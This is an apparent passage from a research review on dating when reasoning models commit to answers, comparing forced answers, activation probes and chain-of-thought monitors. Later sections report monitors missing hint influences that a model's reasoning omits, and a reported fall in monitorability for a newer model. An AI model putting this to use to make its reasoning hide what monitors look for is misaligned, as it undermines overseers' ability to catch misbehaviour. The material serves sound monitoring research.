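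Different rules can place the decision at different points even for the same model. Datta and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues both ran gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort on competition problems from the same source. Datta and colleagues counted nearly 14 changes of answer per trace, the last on average about three quarters of the way through. Scalena and colleagues put the boundary 43–68% of the way through the trace across their four question sets, and report that confidence never fell below $\tau$ afterwards. The two groups selected their traces differently, which may explain some of the gap. Their rules also differ, since Datta and colleagues count every change in the leading answer, however weak the lead, while Scalena and colleagues treat weakly held answers as no guess.

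A small set of options doesn't guarantee an early decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the model chose among four moves, and the forced move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the trace. This happened before the text committed to a move in 752 of the 753 decisions where the text's commitment could be dated, by a median of 523 tokens. Running Dalton's sums on one of the Qwen3 reasoning models, with both definitions applied to the same forced answers, would show how much of the late commitment comes from the addition task and how much from Olmo-3.

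## Whether a forced answer was already held or was produced by asking

The decision times in the last section all come from interrupting the model, which may affect the answer. A model that has to continue the words "The final answer is" will write an answer even if it had none a moment earlier. To determine when the model decided, researchers need to know whether the prompt revealed an answer the model already held or caused it to produce one.

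The demand for an answer may itself produce the answer, for two reasons. In training, the end-of-thinking marker normally comes after the model has finished reasoning, so training may not have covered a marker in the middle of a calculation. The model also runs all its layers again for every token. While it processes the demand and writes the answer, it can combine parts of the prefix that it had not combined before, and compute an answer it did not have when the experimenter cut the trace.

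Models don't always stop reasoning when an end-of-reasoning marker is inserted early. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may go on deriving equations and revising its conclusion where it should be giving its answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B did this so often that nearly all the stopping methods compared failed on it. An answer that follows hundreds of tokens of extra reasoning is poor evidence of what the model had decided when it was interrupted. Reading only the first token after an answer prefix avoids this problem, but the model can still compute something new for that token.

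### What a model can compute when asked

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a forecasting model to answer with an empty reasoning trace. On 67% of test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning freely. The paper calls this "pre-commitment", but the experiment shows only that the model didn't need written reasoning to produce those answers. The model could have worked them out while reading the question or only when it was made to answer, and the output would have been the same.

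A model can do only a limited amount of work at the last moment, though. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that erasing the content of the reasoning reduces accuracy to what a fixed number of passes through the layers can achieve. Those passes can achieve very little on a problem where every step needs the result of the one before. Consistent with this, *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that fewer than 4% of a model's correct answers were available after its first reasoning step. So if a model solves a long serial problem correctly when stopped, it probably did most of the work in the prefix. If it could have answered from memory, the forced answer may not depend on the prefix at all. Some of the earliest reported decisions come from questions of that kind.

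*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes an experiment in which the model could not have held an answer beforehand, because it had never faced the situations it was given. Each one combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the reasoning was cut. It gave the move that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. The model therefore usually leaned clearly towards one move when asked, even without an earlier answer.

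Forcing a model to answer can also fail to recover an answer already written in its reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes a method that tries to end the reasoning where the final answer first appears. In rare cases, the model then gives a different answer.

### Two wordings for the same prefix

Mo and colleagues tested whether early forced answers depend on how the experimenter asks. They had the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B solve problems from three sets of competition mathematics, with three random seeds. They stored each reasoning trace and asked for answers only on copies, so asking could not change the original reasoning. At each position, they asked in two wordings, their own and one from CertaIndex, a published stopping method. They limited each reply to 32 tokens.

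The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points over 46,360 pairs of answers, so the disagreement was not simply due to one wording being worse. If the model had held a firm early answer, even a wrong one, both wordings should have elicited it.

The 46% of early pairs that agreed are harder to interpret. Two blind guesses at a number would rarely match, so the model probably did have a real answer early in some traces. But both wordings can elicit the same placeholder, a value the model writes only because it has to write something. If the model sampled its replies at random, some of the disagreement would have appeared even with identical wording. Asking twice in the same words would measure how much.

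Some placeholder answers last a long time. On a trigonometry problem, the model gave 0 as its forced answer 27 times in a row, from token 64 to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace, before eventually reaching the correct answer, −24/25. When asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the model answered D for more than two thirds of the trace, although the question was not multiple choice.

To see what such answers were, two annotators labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value:

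| What the model had agreed on | Share of the 134 cases |
|---|---|
| An answer it had not converged on, such as an intermediate number or a guess | 56.7% |
| An artifact of the answer format, such as a letter for a question without options | 18.7% |
| A wrong answer it had settled on | 24.6% |

These cases came from an exploratory run with one model, one problem set and a limit of 3,072 tokens per trace. The rule used to identify them required only a few matching answers, which makes unconverged answers more likely. The annotators also had to judge convergence from what the model wrote, so they could have missed an answer that was present only in the activations.

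### An answer can persist before the reasoning has finished

A model may still be working on a problem even when its forced answer stays the same several times in a row. Mo and colleagues searched 1,500 traces from the distilled model for the first run of three matching answers that contained no hedging words such as "wait", and found one in 1,477 traces. The answer at that point was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same traces ran to the end.

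Requiring a longer run helps, but it uses up the savings that early stopping is meant to provide. These results come from 3,420 traces, with a demand every 128 tokens:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

With 12 matching answers required, 216 stops fell on an answer that the model later changed. In 155 of them, the model went on to the right answer, so stopping early prevented a correction. In 45, it replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Prevented corrections outnumber those 16 cases partly because these models often end up correct, and when the final answer is correct, any different earlier answer must be wrong.

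This problem mostly affects people who must decide when to stop a model as it writes. A researcher with the finished trace can see that the model later dropped its placeholder of 0, so won't count it as a decision. But a placeholder that matches the final answer will look like an early decision. Such a match is unlikely on a free-form problem, but on a four-option question a blind guess matches about a quarter of the time. If 60 of 100 traces began with such a guess and the model repeated it until its reasoning produced an answer, about 15 would appear to have been decided from the start.

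### Agreement compared with confidence

A more carefully chosen rule might separate placeholders from settled answers. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules that stop when recent forced answers agree. The rules differed in how many answers they compared, what share had to match, how often they asked and how early they could stop. Some also filtered out hedged or oddly formatted answers. Before the test, the team set three standards:

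| Standard | Largest accuracy loss allowed | Smallest token saving required |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% |

A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and seed. On the development problems, no rule met any standard. Rules that lost at most 1 point saved no more than 0.2% of the tokens, and saving 10% meant losing at least 2.66 points.

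The size of this failure depends on the averaging. One problem set had only six development problems, and all 18 combinations counted equally, so a single lost answer there lowered the overall accuracy by

$$\frac{100}{6\times 18}\approx 0.93$$

points, nearly the whole conservative allowance. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the best rule within that allowance saved 9.13%, just short of the required 10%. On the training problems, 478 rules had met the conservative standard, so testing on those alone would have suggested that agreement works.

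Confidence in the answer did better than agreement. Yang and colleagues' method, DEER (dynamic early exit in reasoning), waits until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change in its line of thought. It then replaces that word with a demand for an answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$C=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_k p_{i,k}\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of token $k$ at position $i$ of the answer. If $C$ is above a threshold, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.95, the model stops reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and continues. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 gets $C\approx 0.956$, which is just enough.

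In Mo and colleagues' test, a variant of DEER met all three standards with a threshold of 0.995, losing 0.33 points of accuracy and saving 28.2% of the tokens. (A sentence in their appendix implies that DEER failed the conservative standard, but their reported results contradict it.) With a threshold of 0.95, the variant lost 5.87 points and met none of the standards. Most of DEER's advantage in accuracy came from using confidence. When the team checked for agreement at DEER's stopping points instead of at their own, the accuracy losses did not shrink.

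DEER still depends on forced answers, and a model can be confident in a wrong one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, found that stopping on the confidence of a single answer gave 0.44 accuracy on hard mathematics, compared with 0.55 for full reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ran DEER with its default settings on five models, and it lost an average of 1.7 to 11.6 points across mathematics and science questions, depending on the model. So DEER's success in Mo and colleagues' test is good evidence that confidence contains information that repetition lacks, but not that a model has settled on a forced answer when it is confident in it.

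*When Is Thinking Enough?* points to a less intrusive signal: whether the model itself writes the end-of-thinking marker after a trial answer. For Qwen3 models, this was a better guide to when to stop reasoning than the confidence of the trial answer. The experimenter still has to ask for that answer, but the model can then continue reasoning.

### How far the objection reaches

The wording results are a strong reason to distrust early forced answers on free-form mathematics, but a much weaker reason to distrust answers near the end of a trace, where the two wordings agreed 84% of the time. The wording test used only competition mathematics and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while much of the work on early decisions uses four-option questions.

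On those questions, comparing the probabilities of the four letters rules out intermediate numbers and invalid replies, and distinguishes a near tie from a firm preference. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe that works without asking the model for an answer, and its confidence tracked the accuracy of forced answers on MMLU. This is some evidence that asking did not create most of those answers, although a probe may also detect information from which the model could compute an answer when asked.

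Stopping rules behave differently on free-form and multiple-choice questions. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed token limit, using Qwen3 for free-form mathematics. There, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than the fixed limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set, it saved fewer tokens than the fixed limit on average. Results for DEER on GPQA-Diamond differ even for the same model. With Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues found that DEER lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 53.2%, but *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.6%. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

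Mo and colleagues suggested, but did not test, requiring a model to give the same answer to two wordings of the demand. Cheng and colleagues' method comes close to this. They ask the model once to summarise and answer, and once for a corrected answer after telling it that its earlier reasoning was wrong. On olympiad mathematics, the two replies agreed increasingly often as a trace approached a correct solution, but remained unstable in traces that ended wrong. A stopping rule that combined this agreement with confidence cut token use by 30.2% to 39.8% and slightly raised average accuracy in all three models tested.

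The misleading demand may make this test too strict for measuring decisions, because a model can give up even a settled answer when told it made a mistake.

Getting the same answer to different wordings can't show when the model worked it out. A model that knows the capital of France will answer Paris to almost any wording, whether it retrieved the name while reading the question or only when forced to answer. Varying the wording can expose placeholder answers, but it can't distinguish an answer already in the activations from one the model reliably computes on demand.

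None of these experiments used option probabilities to measure how often two neutral wordings agree at each position of a multiple-choice trace. Cheng and colleagues applied their stopping rule to GPQA-Diamond, but they charted agreement along the trace only for olympiad mathematics. No one has tested whether the answers that survive a change of wording are also the ones that nearly all sampled continuations reach. Until someone runs these tests on larger reasoning models, the 54% figure can't be used to correct early decision times on MMLU or GPQA-Diamond.

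### Traces that run out of tokens

A limit on the length of a trace can distort results even without a forced answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Reasoning seemed to help with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where the model recommended walking in 45% to 95% of its sampled responses, depending on the instructions before the question.

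But 35 of the responses with reasoning contained no recommendation, and in 31 of those the model had run out of tokens before it finished reasoning. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, every response finished, and the model recommended walking 85% to 100% of the time, the same range as without reasoning. The apparent benefit had come from counting unfinished responses as if the model had avoided the mistake. For example, if 10 of 20 responses run out of tokens and 9 of the other 10 are wrong, 45% of all responses are wrong, but 90% of the finished ones are.

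A similar mistake can occur in forced-answer studies. Suppose a trace would have run to 3,000 tokens, but the token limit stops it at 1,000. If the researcher treats the forced answer at that point as final, an answer that has been stable since token 200 seems to have been decided a fifth of the way through, even though the model might have changed it at token 2,500. Leaving out unfinished traces avoids this error but biases the sample towards shorter traces, which tend to come from easier problems.

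Some of Mo and colleagues' results depend on whether unfinished traces are included. Their comparison of 155 harmful stops with 16 helpful ones leaves those traces out. When they included them and counted their final answers as wrong, the number of helpful stops rose to 57. For the rule that required 30 matching answers, the balance reversed, with 30 harmful stops and 39 helpful ones.

### What a measurement should report

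A forced-answer study should report the exact wording of the demand for an answer, the token limit on the reply, the sampling settings, and how often the model continued reasoning instead of answering. For multiple-choice questions, it should also report the total probability of the option letters before rescaling.

The researchers should put at least two wordings to the same prefixes and report agreement by position. With only four possible answers, they also need to correct for chance. If $q_k$ and $r_k$ are the shares of prefixes on which the two wordings produce letter $k$, the expected agreement between unrelated answers is $E=\sum_k q_kr_k$. With an observed agreement of $A$, a standard correction is

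$$\kappa=\frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose both wordings produce A on 70% of prefixes and each other letter on 10%. Then $E=0.52$, and an observed agreement of 60% gives a $\kappa$ of only about 0.17.

Asking several times with the same wording shows how much of the remaining variation comes from sampling. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers at each of several random stopping points. Accuracy sometimes fell later in a trace by more than their model of sampling noise predicted.

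A study should also measure which answer the model gives when it has no relevant information. Jo did this for an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked whether the model would say walk or drive, the oracle answered "drive" in 83% of the clear readings taken from unrelated prompts, so a reading of "drive" on the car-wash question was weak evidence. The wording of the question also mattered. On activations that included the model's own recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases with the walk-or-drive question, but in only 2 of 16 when asked openly what answer the model would give. The equivalent check for forced answers is to remove the content of the options and record which letter the model tends to choose.

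The report should state how many traces reached the token limit and how the researchers counted them. It should give separate results for traces that ended right and wrong, and for traces in which the forced answer never changed. The last group needs the most scrutiny, because a placeholder guess that happens to match the final answer produces the same series of answers as a real early decision.

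## Monitors that read the reasoning text

A chain-of-thought monitor reads a copy of the reasoning text and never interrupts the model, so it can't influence the model's answer. To find when the model decided, a researcher runs the monitor on longer and longer prefixes of the trace. Each time, the monitor gives an option letter or "N/A", for no answer yet. The decision time is either the first step at which the monitor gives the model's final answer or the first step after which its output stays on that answer.

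Reading every prefix separately is expensive. For a trace of 100 steps with 50 tokens each, the monitor reads

$$50\times(1+2+\dots+100)=252{,}500$$

tokens, about fifty times the length of the trace. Showing the monitor the whole trace once and asking for a step number would cost far less. But the monitor would then know how the trace ended, and might treat an early passing remark as a commitment because it turned out to match the final answer.

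### How the instructions shift the measured time

Boppana and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which answer the model would most likely choose if it continued reasoning. That is a request for a prediction, although their paper describes the monitor as judging whether the model has committed to an answer. A reader can often predict a conclusion before the writer commits to it, so this wording favours early times. Most of the other instructions favour later ones:

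| Instruction to the monitor | Probable effect on the measured time |
|---|---|
| Predict the answer the model will end up choosing | Earlier, because a lean is enough |
| Do not solve the question | Later, because the monitor should ignore what it knows |
| Use only evidence from the text so far | Later, for the same reason |
| Treat listing or explaining the options as neutral | Later, because naming an option is not enough |
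| Look for cues such as "this seems correct" or "we can rule this out" | Earlier, because the text need not state an answer outright |
| Reply "N/A" if there is no clear signal | Later, because doubtful cases count as undecided |

These effects are inferred from the wording. Measuring them would require running the monitor on the same traces with one instruction removed at a time.

The instruction about listing options is very important for multiple-choice questions. Models often discuss A first, and without the instruction a monitor might report A for that reason alone. But the instruction may also make the monitor miss a real preference that shows only in how the model describes an option.

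The cues can also mislead. "Therefore" is on the list of positive cues, but it appears in many calculations before they reach an answer. Negative cues can reveal an answer the text hasn't named. If the model has ruled out A, B and D, the monitor can reasonably reply C.

Boppana and colleagues allowed "N/A" partly to make the monitor less likely to work out an answer from its own knowledge. This complicates comparisons with a probe, which always picks a letter. Suppose the monitor replies "N/A" on 70 of 100 traces and names the final answer on 27 of the other 30. If "N/A" counts as wrong, the monitor's accuracy is 27%, about the same as guessing, even though 90% of the letters it named were correct. A study should report both figures.

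### Searching for a phrase

A much simpler reader is a program that searches for "the answer is" followed by a letter. It costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time and can't solve the question. But it can't distinguish a conclusion from a supposition, and it misses conclusions in other words. In this invented trace, the final answer is C, and the program reports the latest match:

| Step | Text | Phrase search | Monitor |
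|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Option A assumes a constant volume." | none | N/A |
| 2 | "If the answer is D, the pressure has to fall." | D | N/A |
| 3 | "C seems right, since the pressure rises." | D | C |
| 4 | "Wait, I should check B properly." | D | N/A |
| 5 | "B fails too, so the answer is C." | C | C |

The phrase search reports a wrong answer at step 2 and the right one at step 5. The monitor first names C at step 3 but does not name it consistently until step 5. Instructing the monitor to accept only explicit statements would remove its early reply, and both methods would then give step 5.

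In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) searched traces for the words "hint", "expert" and "metadata" to find those that mentioned a hint in the prompt. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, label a sample. The keyword search caught nearly all the mentions that GPT-5-nano found, which is good evidence that it missed few. It could still have flagged traces by mistake, for example in a law question about an expert witness.

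### Relying on the text too little or too much

A monitor may solve the question itself. On an easy question, a strong monitor can answer correctly without reading any of the trace, and telling it to ignore its own answer may not work. Because the model usually gets easy questions right, the monitor's answer will tend to match the model's final answer and make the model appear to have decided early.

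Researchers can check whether a monitor is solving the question itself, rather than reading the model's answer from the reasoning, by giving it the question with an empty prefix. The right reply is always "N/A", so any letter must come from the question. As with probes, they can also look at traces that end in a wrong answer. A monitor that solves the question will tend to give the correct letter instead of the model's.

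Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem while designing tests for monitors. In one test, monitors had to judge whether a hint had changed a model's answer. When hints could point to a wrong option, monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, because they could often tell just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. The team then made every hint point to the correct answer, which removed this shortcut.

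A monitor can also take the text too literally and treat a passing guess as a commitment. Another of the team's tests found a related bias in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which read prefixes of reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and predicted whether the model would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. Every prefix ended just before Qwen3-32B stated an answer, but after half of them it nearly always went on reasoning for at least 200 tokens. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop for 67% to 100% of the prefixes, depending on its instructions and examples.

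A model can keep reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In one of the published traces, Qwen3-32B worked out that the answer to a counting problem was 16, then checked it 13 times without changing it. A monitor that took the first "the answer is 16" as the end of the reasoning would still get the answer right, even though the reasoning continued. The same rule would give the wrong answer in the Python trace, where the model wrote in favour of B before correcting itself.

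### Whether a hint decided the answer

To test how well a monitor reads a trace, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the answer without relying on the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin created such cases by asking each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier reply written in the model's name, or a tag marking one option as correct. They called the model's reasoning motivated if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, and aligned if it gave the same answer both times.

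Each label depends on only one run with the hint and one without, so some switches could have had other causes. But the models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one, which suggests that the hint caused most of the switches.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B on four question sets, including MMLU. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the prompt with the hint, a description of the hint, the full trace and the final answer. It scored from 0 to 1 how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint. The probe was a small non-linear classifier that read the activations of one token.

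At the end of the trace, the probe separated motivated from aligned answers better than the monitor did for all three models, though by a smaller margin for Llama. A probe applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor did with the whole trace. In one case, Qwen3-8B switched from A to B after a hint, and its reasoning supported B without mentioning the hint. The monitor classified the answer as independent of the hint, while the probe gave a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

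The comparison favours the probe in several ways. For two of the three kinds of hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed the traces that matched their keywords, which a monitor could most easily have caught. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model and had no labelled examples, while the probe learned from thousands. Most of the hints pointed to wrong options, so a stronger monitor might have scored well by solving the questions, as happened in Ivanova and colleagues' early version. The experiment is good evidence that a small, untrained monitor misses influences that the reasoning text doesn't mention, but it isn't enough to rank monitors and probes in general.

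It also doesn't show that the models chose the hinted answer before reasoning. The early probe's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 when the task was to pick out motivated cases from all responses, including those where the model resisted the hint. A model may be more likely to follow a hint on a question it finds hard, and a probe that detected the difficulty would predict the outcome without finding any answer in the activations.

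### Nine tests that monitors find hard

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks to be difficult for a monitor that reads the text. They got most of the correct labels by running the model many times, to avoid relying on a single random outcome. They compared GPT-5.2 with probes and with classifiers based on TF-IDF word counts. For most tasks, they tuned each method once and tested it on both similar and different material. For two tasks, including the one about when the model would stop reasoning, they used one set of test questions and tuned each method twice, once on similar material and once on different.

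For the yes-or-no tasks, the main score multiplies the share of "yes" cases a method catches by the share of "no" cases it correctly rejects. Random guessing gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and always answering "yes" gives 0. A monitor that tends to answer "yes" can therefore score badly even if it ranks the cases fairly well.

This affected predictions of when the model would stop reasoning. Monitors that gave a confidence score had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.62 when tuned on similar material, so they ranked the prefixes slightly better than chance. When tuned on different material, the monitors did worse than chance, while all the probes had an AUC above 0.90. The word-count classifiers also did far better than the monitors, although they used the same text. So the text contained useful clues that GPT-5.2 had missed, and a better monitor might have found them. OpenAI similarly treats monitorability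 as depending on both the monitor and the model being monitored.

Monitors did much better at detecting outside influence on familiar material. In one task, the user stated an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the method had to tell whether this had swayed the model. A monitor with a few examples scored 0.825, slightly ahead of a linear probe's 0.809. When the team moved to judging sarcasm, both fell to about chance. In the task that used only correct hints, which came from a "Stanford professor", the monitor also started ahead:

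| Method | Similar material | Different material |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The test on different material had only 20 questions, so the attention probe's lead is uncertain. Monitors also did well at identifying traces that were unusually long for their question, and only the attention probe matched them. Unlike a classifier based on word counts, a language model can estimate how much reasoning a question should need.

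The task closest to dating a decision asked how undecided the model was partway through its reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence and calculated the entropy of the four letter probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one letter has all the probability and $\ln 4\approx1.39$ when all four are equally likely. The methods estimated this entropy from the prefix. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average.

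On questions similar to the training material, the attention probe scored 0.42 and the monitor 0.25. On different questions, their median scores were −0.88 and −1.64. The team suspects that the methods detected some information about confidence but put it on the wrong scale, since average entropy varied from about 0.03 on one question set to 0.45 on another. A monitor might therefore be able to tell that a model is becoming more certain, but not how certain it is.

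The target entropy also depends on how the demand for an answer is worded. When the team tried five wordings on five questions, the rank correlation between the resulting entropy series averaged 0.62. The team considers this broadly robust, but the series can still differ considerably at individual sentences. A monitor that sees only the prefix, and not the wording of the demand, therefore can't estimate the entropy perfectly.

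*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a paper on the nine tasks, reports that human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. Human judgement is therefore a poor standard for tasks like these, though people can check whether a monitor has followed an explicit statement in the text.

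The results are weak evidence of how often monitors fail in ordinary use, because Ivanova and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for monitors. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which introduced five such tasks, reports that current language models have already saturated existing monitoring benchmarks. Monitors often succeed when the evidence is plain in the text. The team also used only one monitor model and took the traces for each task from a single model.

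### Predicting behaviour before the reasoning ends

Some researchers try to predict a model's behavior rather than the letter it will answer with. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether an unfinished reasoning trace can be used to predict the safety of the final response. A linear probe on the activations predicted this better than text-based methods, which included language models and human readers.

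*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) followed this up by tracking how a probe's output changes along the trace. For predicting mistakes in mathematics, its classifiers came close to their best performance with only 5% of the reasoning tokens. For detecting harmful behaviour, they improved gradually as they received more of the trace. How much the probe's output fluctuated mattered most for mathematical mistakes, while the value it settled at mattered most for harmful behaviour.

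In mathematics, the classifier may have succeeded early partly because it detected how hard the problem was, as with David's correctness probes, so the early result doesn't necessarily mean that the model had already made its mistake. The gradual improvement on harmful behaviour is more encouraging for text monitors, because it suggests that the later reasoning adds information. But *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* measured this improvement using activations, so it doesn't show how much of that information a reader could find in the text.

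### What a monitor can and can't see

A monitor needs only the text, so outsiders can use one on any model whose reasoning they can see, and it isn't limited to a fixed set of answers. It can also explain its scores. Mirtaheri and Belkin's monitor wrote a short explanation with each one, which a person could compare with the trace, whereas a probe gives only a number, such as 0.954. However, the monitor's explanation might not be the real basis for its score.

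The monitor's main limitation is that it can't detect anything the model doesn't write down. During the first round of the "New World Order" trace, a monitor that follows its instructions should reply "N/A" while the model is describing the options, even if the activations already strongly indicate B. On MMLU, the monitor lagged well behind the probe. A reply of "N/A" therefore doesn't show that the model is undecided.

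Models can differ in how much they write down. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released to selected customers in September 2026. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain the drop. According to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease means Astra's reasoning contains less of the information that would reveal its misbehaviour. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research.

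OpenAI measured whether the reasoning text reveals misbehaviour, not when it reveals an answer, so these results don't show that a monitor would identify Astra's answers later in the reasoning. But they make decision times harder to compare between models. If a newer model writes less about the answer it is leaning towards, a monitor will identify that answer later, even if the model settles on it at the same point as an older model does.

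## The three methods compared on the same traces

Boppana and colleagues ran all three methods on the same traces. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answered 528 MMLU-Redux questions that were not used to train the probes, and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions. At each step of a trace, the team compared the probe's predicted letter, the forced answer and the monitor's reply with the model's final answer.

For both models on MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer far more often than chance from the start of the reasoning. The monitor matched it much less often at first but caught up quickly. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved at more similar rates.

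The paper describes the starting accuracy on GPQA-Diamond as "around chance", but another of its charts implies a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1. At the beginning of the reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on 40% of questions. If each had accuracy $a$ and their errors were unrelated, then

$$(1-a)^2=0.4,\qquad a\approx 0.37$$

The two methods read the same model, so their errors probably coincide more often than that, which would make $a$ even higher. With 157 questions, 37% is more than three standard errors above 25%, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have leaned somewhat towards its final answer even on the hard questions.

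### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the probe (or the forced answer) and the monitor performativity. They summarise how it changes in a performativity rate. To calculate it, they smooth the accuracy curves with a quadratic fit, take the difference between the two slopes in each 5% of the trace, and average the differences:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
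|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Let $P(x)$ and $M(x)$ be the fitted accuracies of the probe and the monitor at position $x$, where 0 is the start of the trace and 1 is the end. The average slope of a curve is its total rise, so if the absolute value is taken after averaging, the rate is

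$$R=\big|\,[P(0)-M(0)]-[P(1)-M(1)]\,\big|$$

This is how much the gap changes over the trace. A rate of 0.417 means DeepSeek-R1's monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe did.

The rate can therefore be zero even when the gap is large. In an invented example, a probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while a monitor's rises from 30% to 60%. Both gain 30 points, so the rate is zero and the reasoning counts as genuine, although the monitor is 30 points behind throughout. When both methods are nearly always right by the end, as they tend to be on MMLU, the rate is close to the gap at the start, before the monitor has any reasoning to read.

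The rates on the two question sets differ far more for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU. Poor transfer of the GPT-OSS probe can't fully explain this, because the forced answers show the same pattern. The abstract's description of reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as "genuine" fits DeepSeek-R1 better than GPT-OSS. The table has no error margins. With 157 questions, accuracy at one position has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a rate of 0.012 is probably indistinguishable from one of 0.05.

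### When the probe and the forced answer disagree

The probe and the forced answer often gave different letters, and which of them was more often right about the final answer depended on the model:

| Model and questions | More often right when they disagreed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Forced answer at the start, with the lead shrinking later |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer, slightly |
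| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | Probe |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer |

This fits the performativity rates on MMLU, which are higher with the forced answer for DeepSeek-R1 and with the probe for GPT-OSS. Neither method can serve as the standard for the other. For GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues suspect the probe is at fault, which they trained only on MMLU. Until near the end of those traces, the most common outcome was that both methods were wrong.

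The smaller distilled models show more clearly how forced answers can go wrong. In the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe beat the forced answer throughout the trace. In those with 14 and 32 billion, the two were about equally accurate in the first half, but the forced answer became less accurate in the second half.

The models probably still encoded their answers during that late fall, since probe accuracy didn't fall with it. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model is working on when they interrupt it. Dalton's explanation for wrong sums in mid-calculation is similar. On these traces, dating each decision to the point where the forced answer stops changing would place many decisions too late.

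The team also concludes that larger models reason more performatively on the same questions. The probe on the 1.5-billion model started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace, while the probe on the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start. Probes on the models in between had similar accuracy curves, though those models ranged more than fourfold in size. The distilled models also differ from the full DeepSeek-R1 in being built on Qwen models, and the probes on some of them trained badly. A larger model plausibly recalls more answers and so needs less reasoning on MMLU, but these results can't separate that from the effects of training and probe quality.

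### What the gap with the monitor can show

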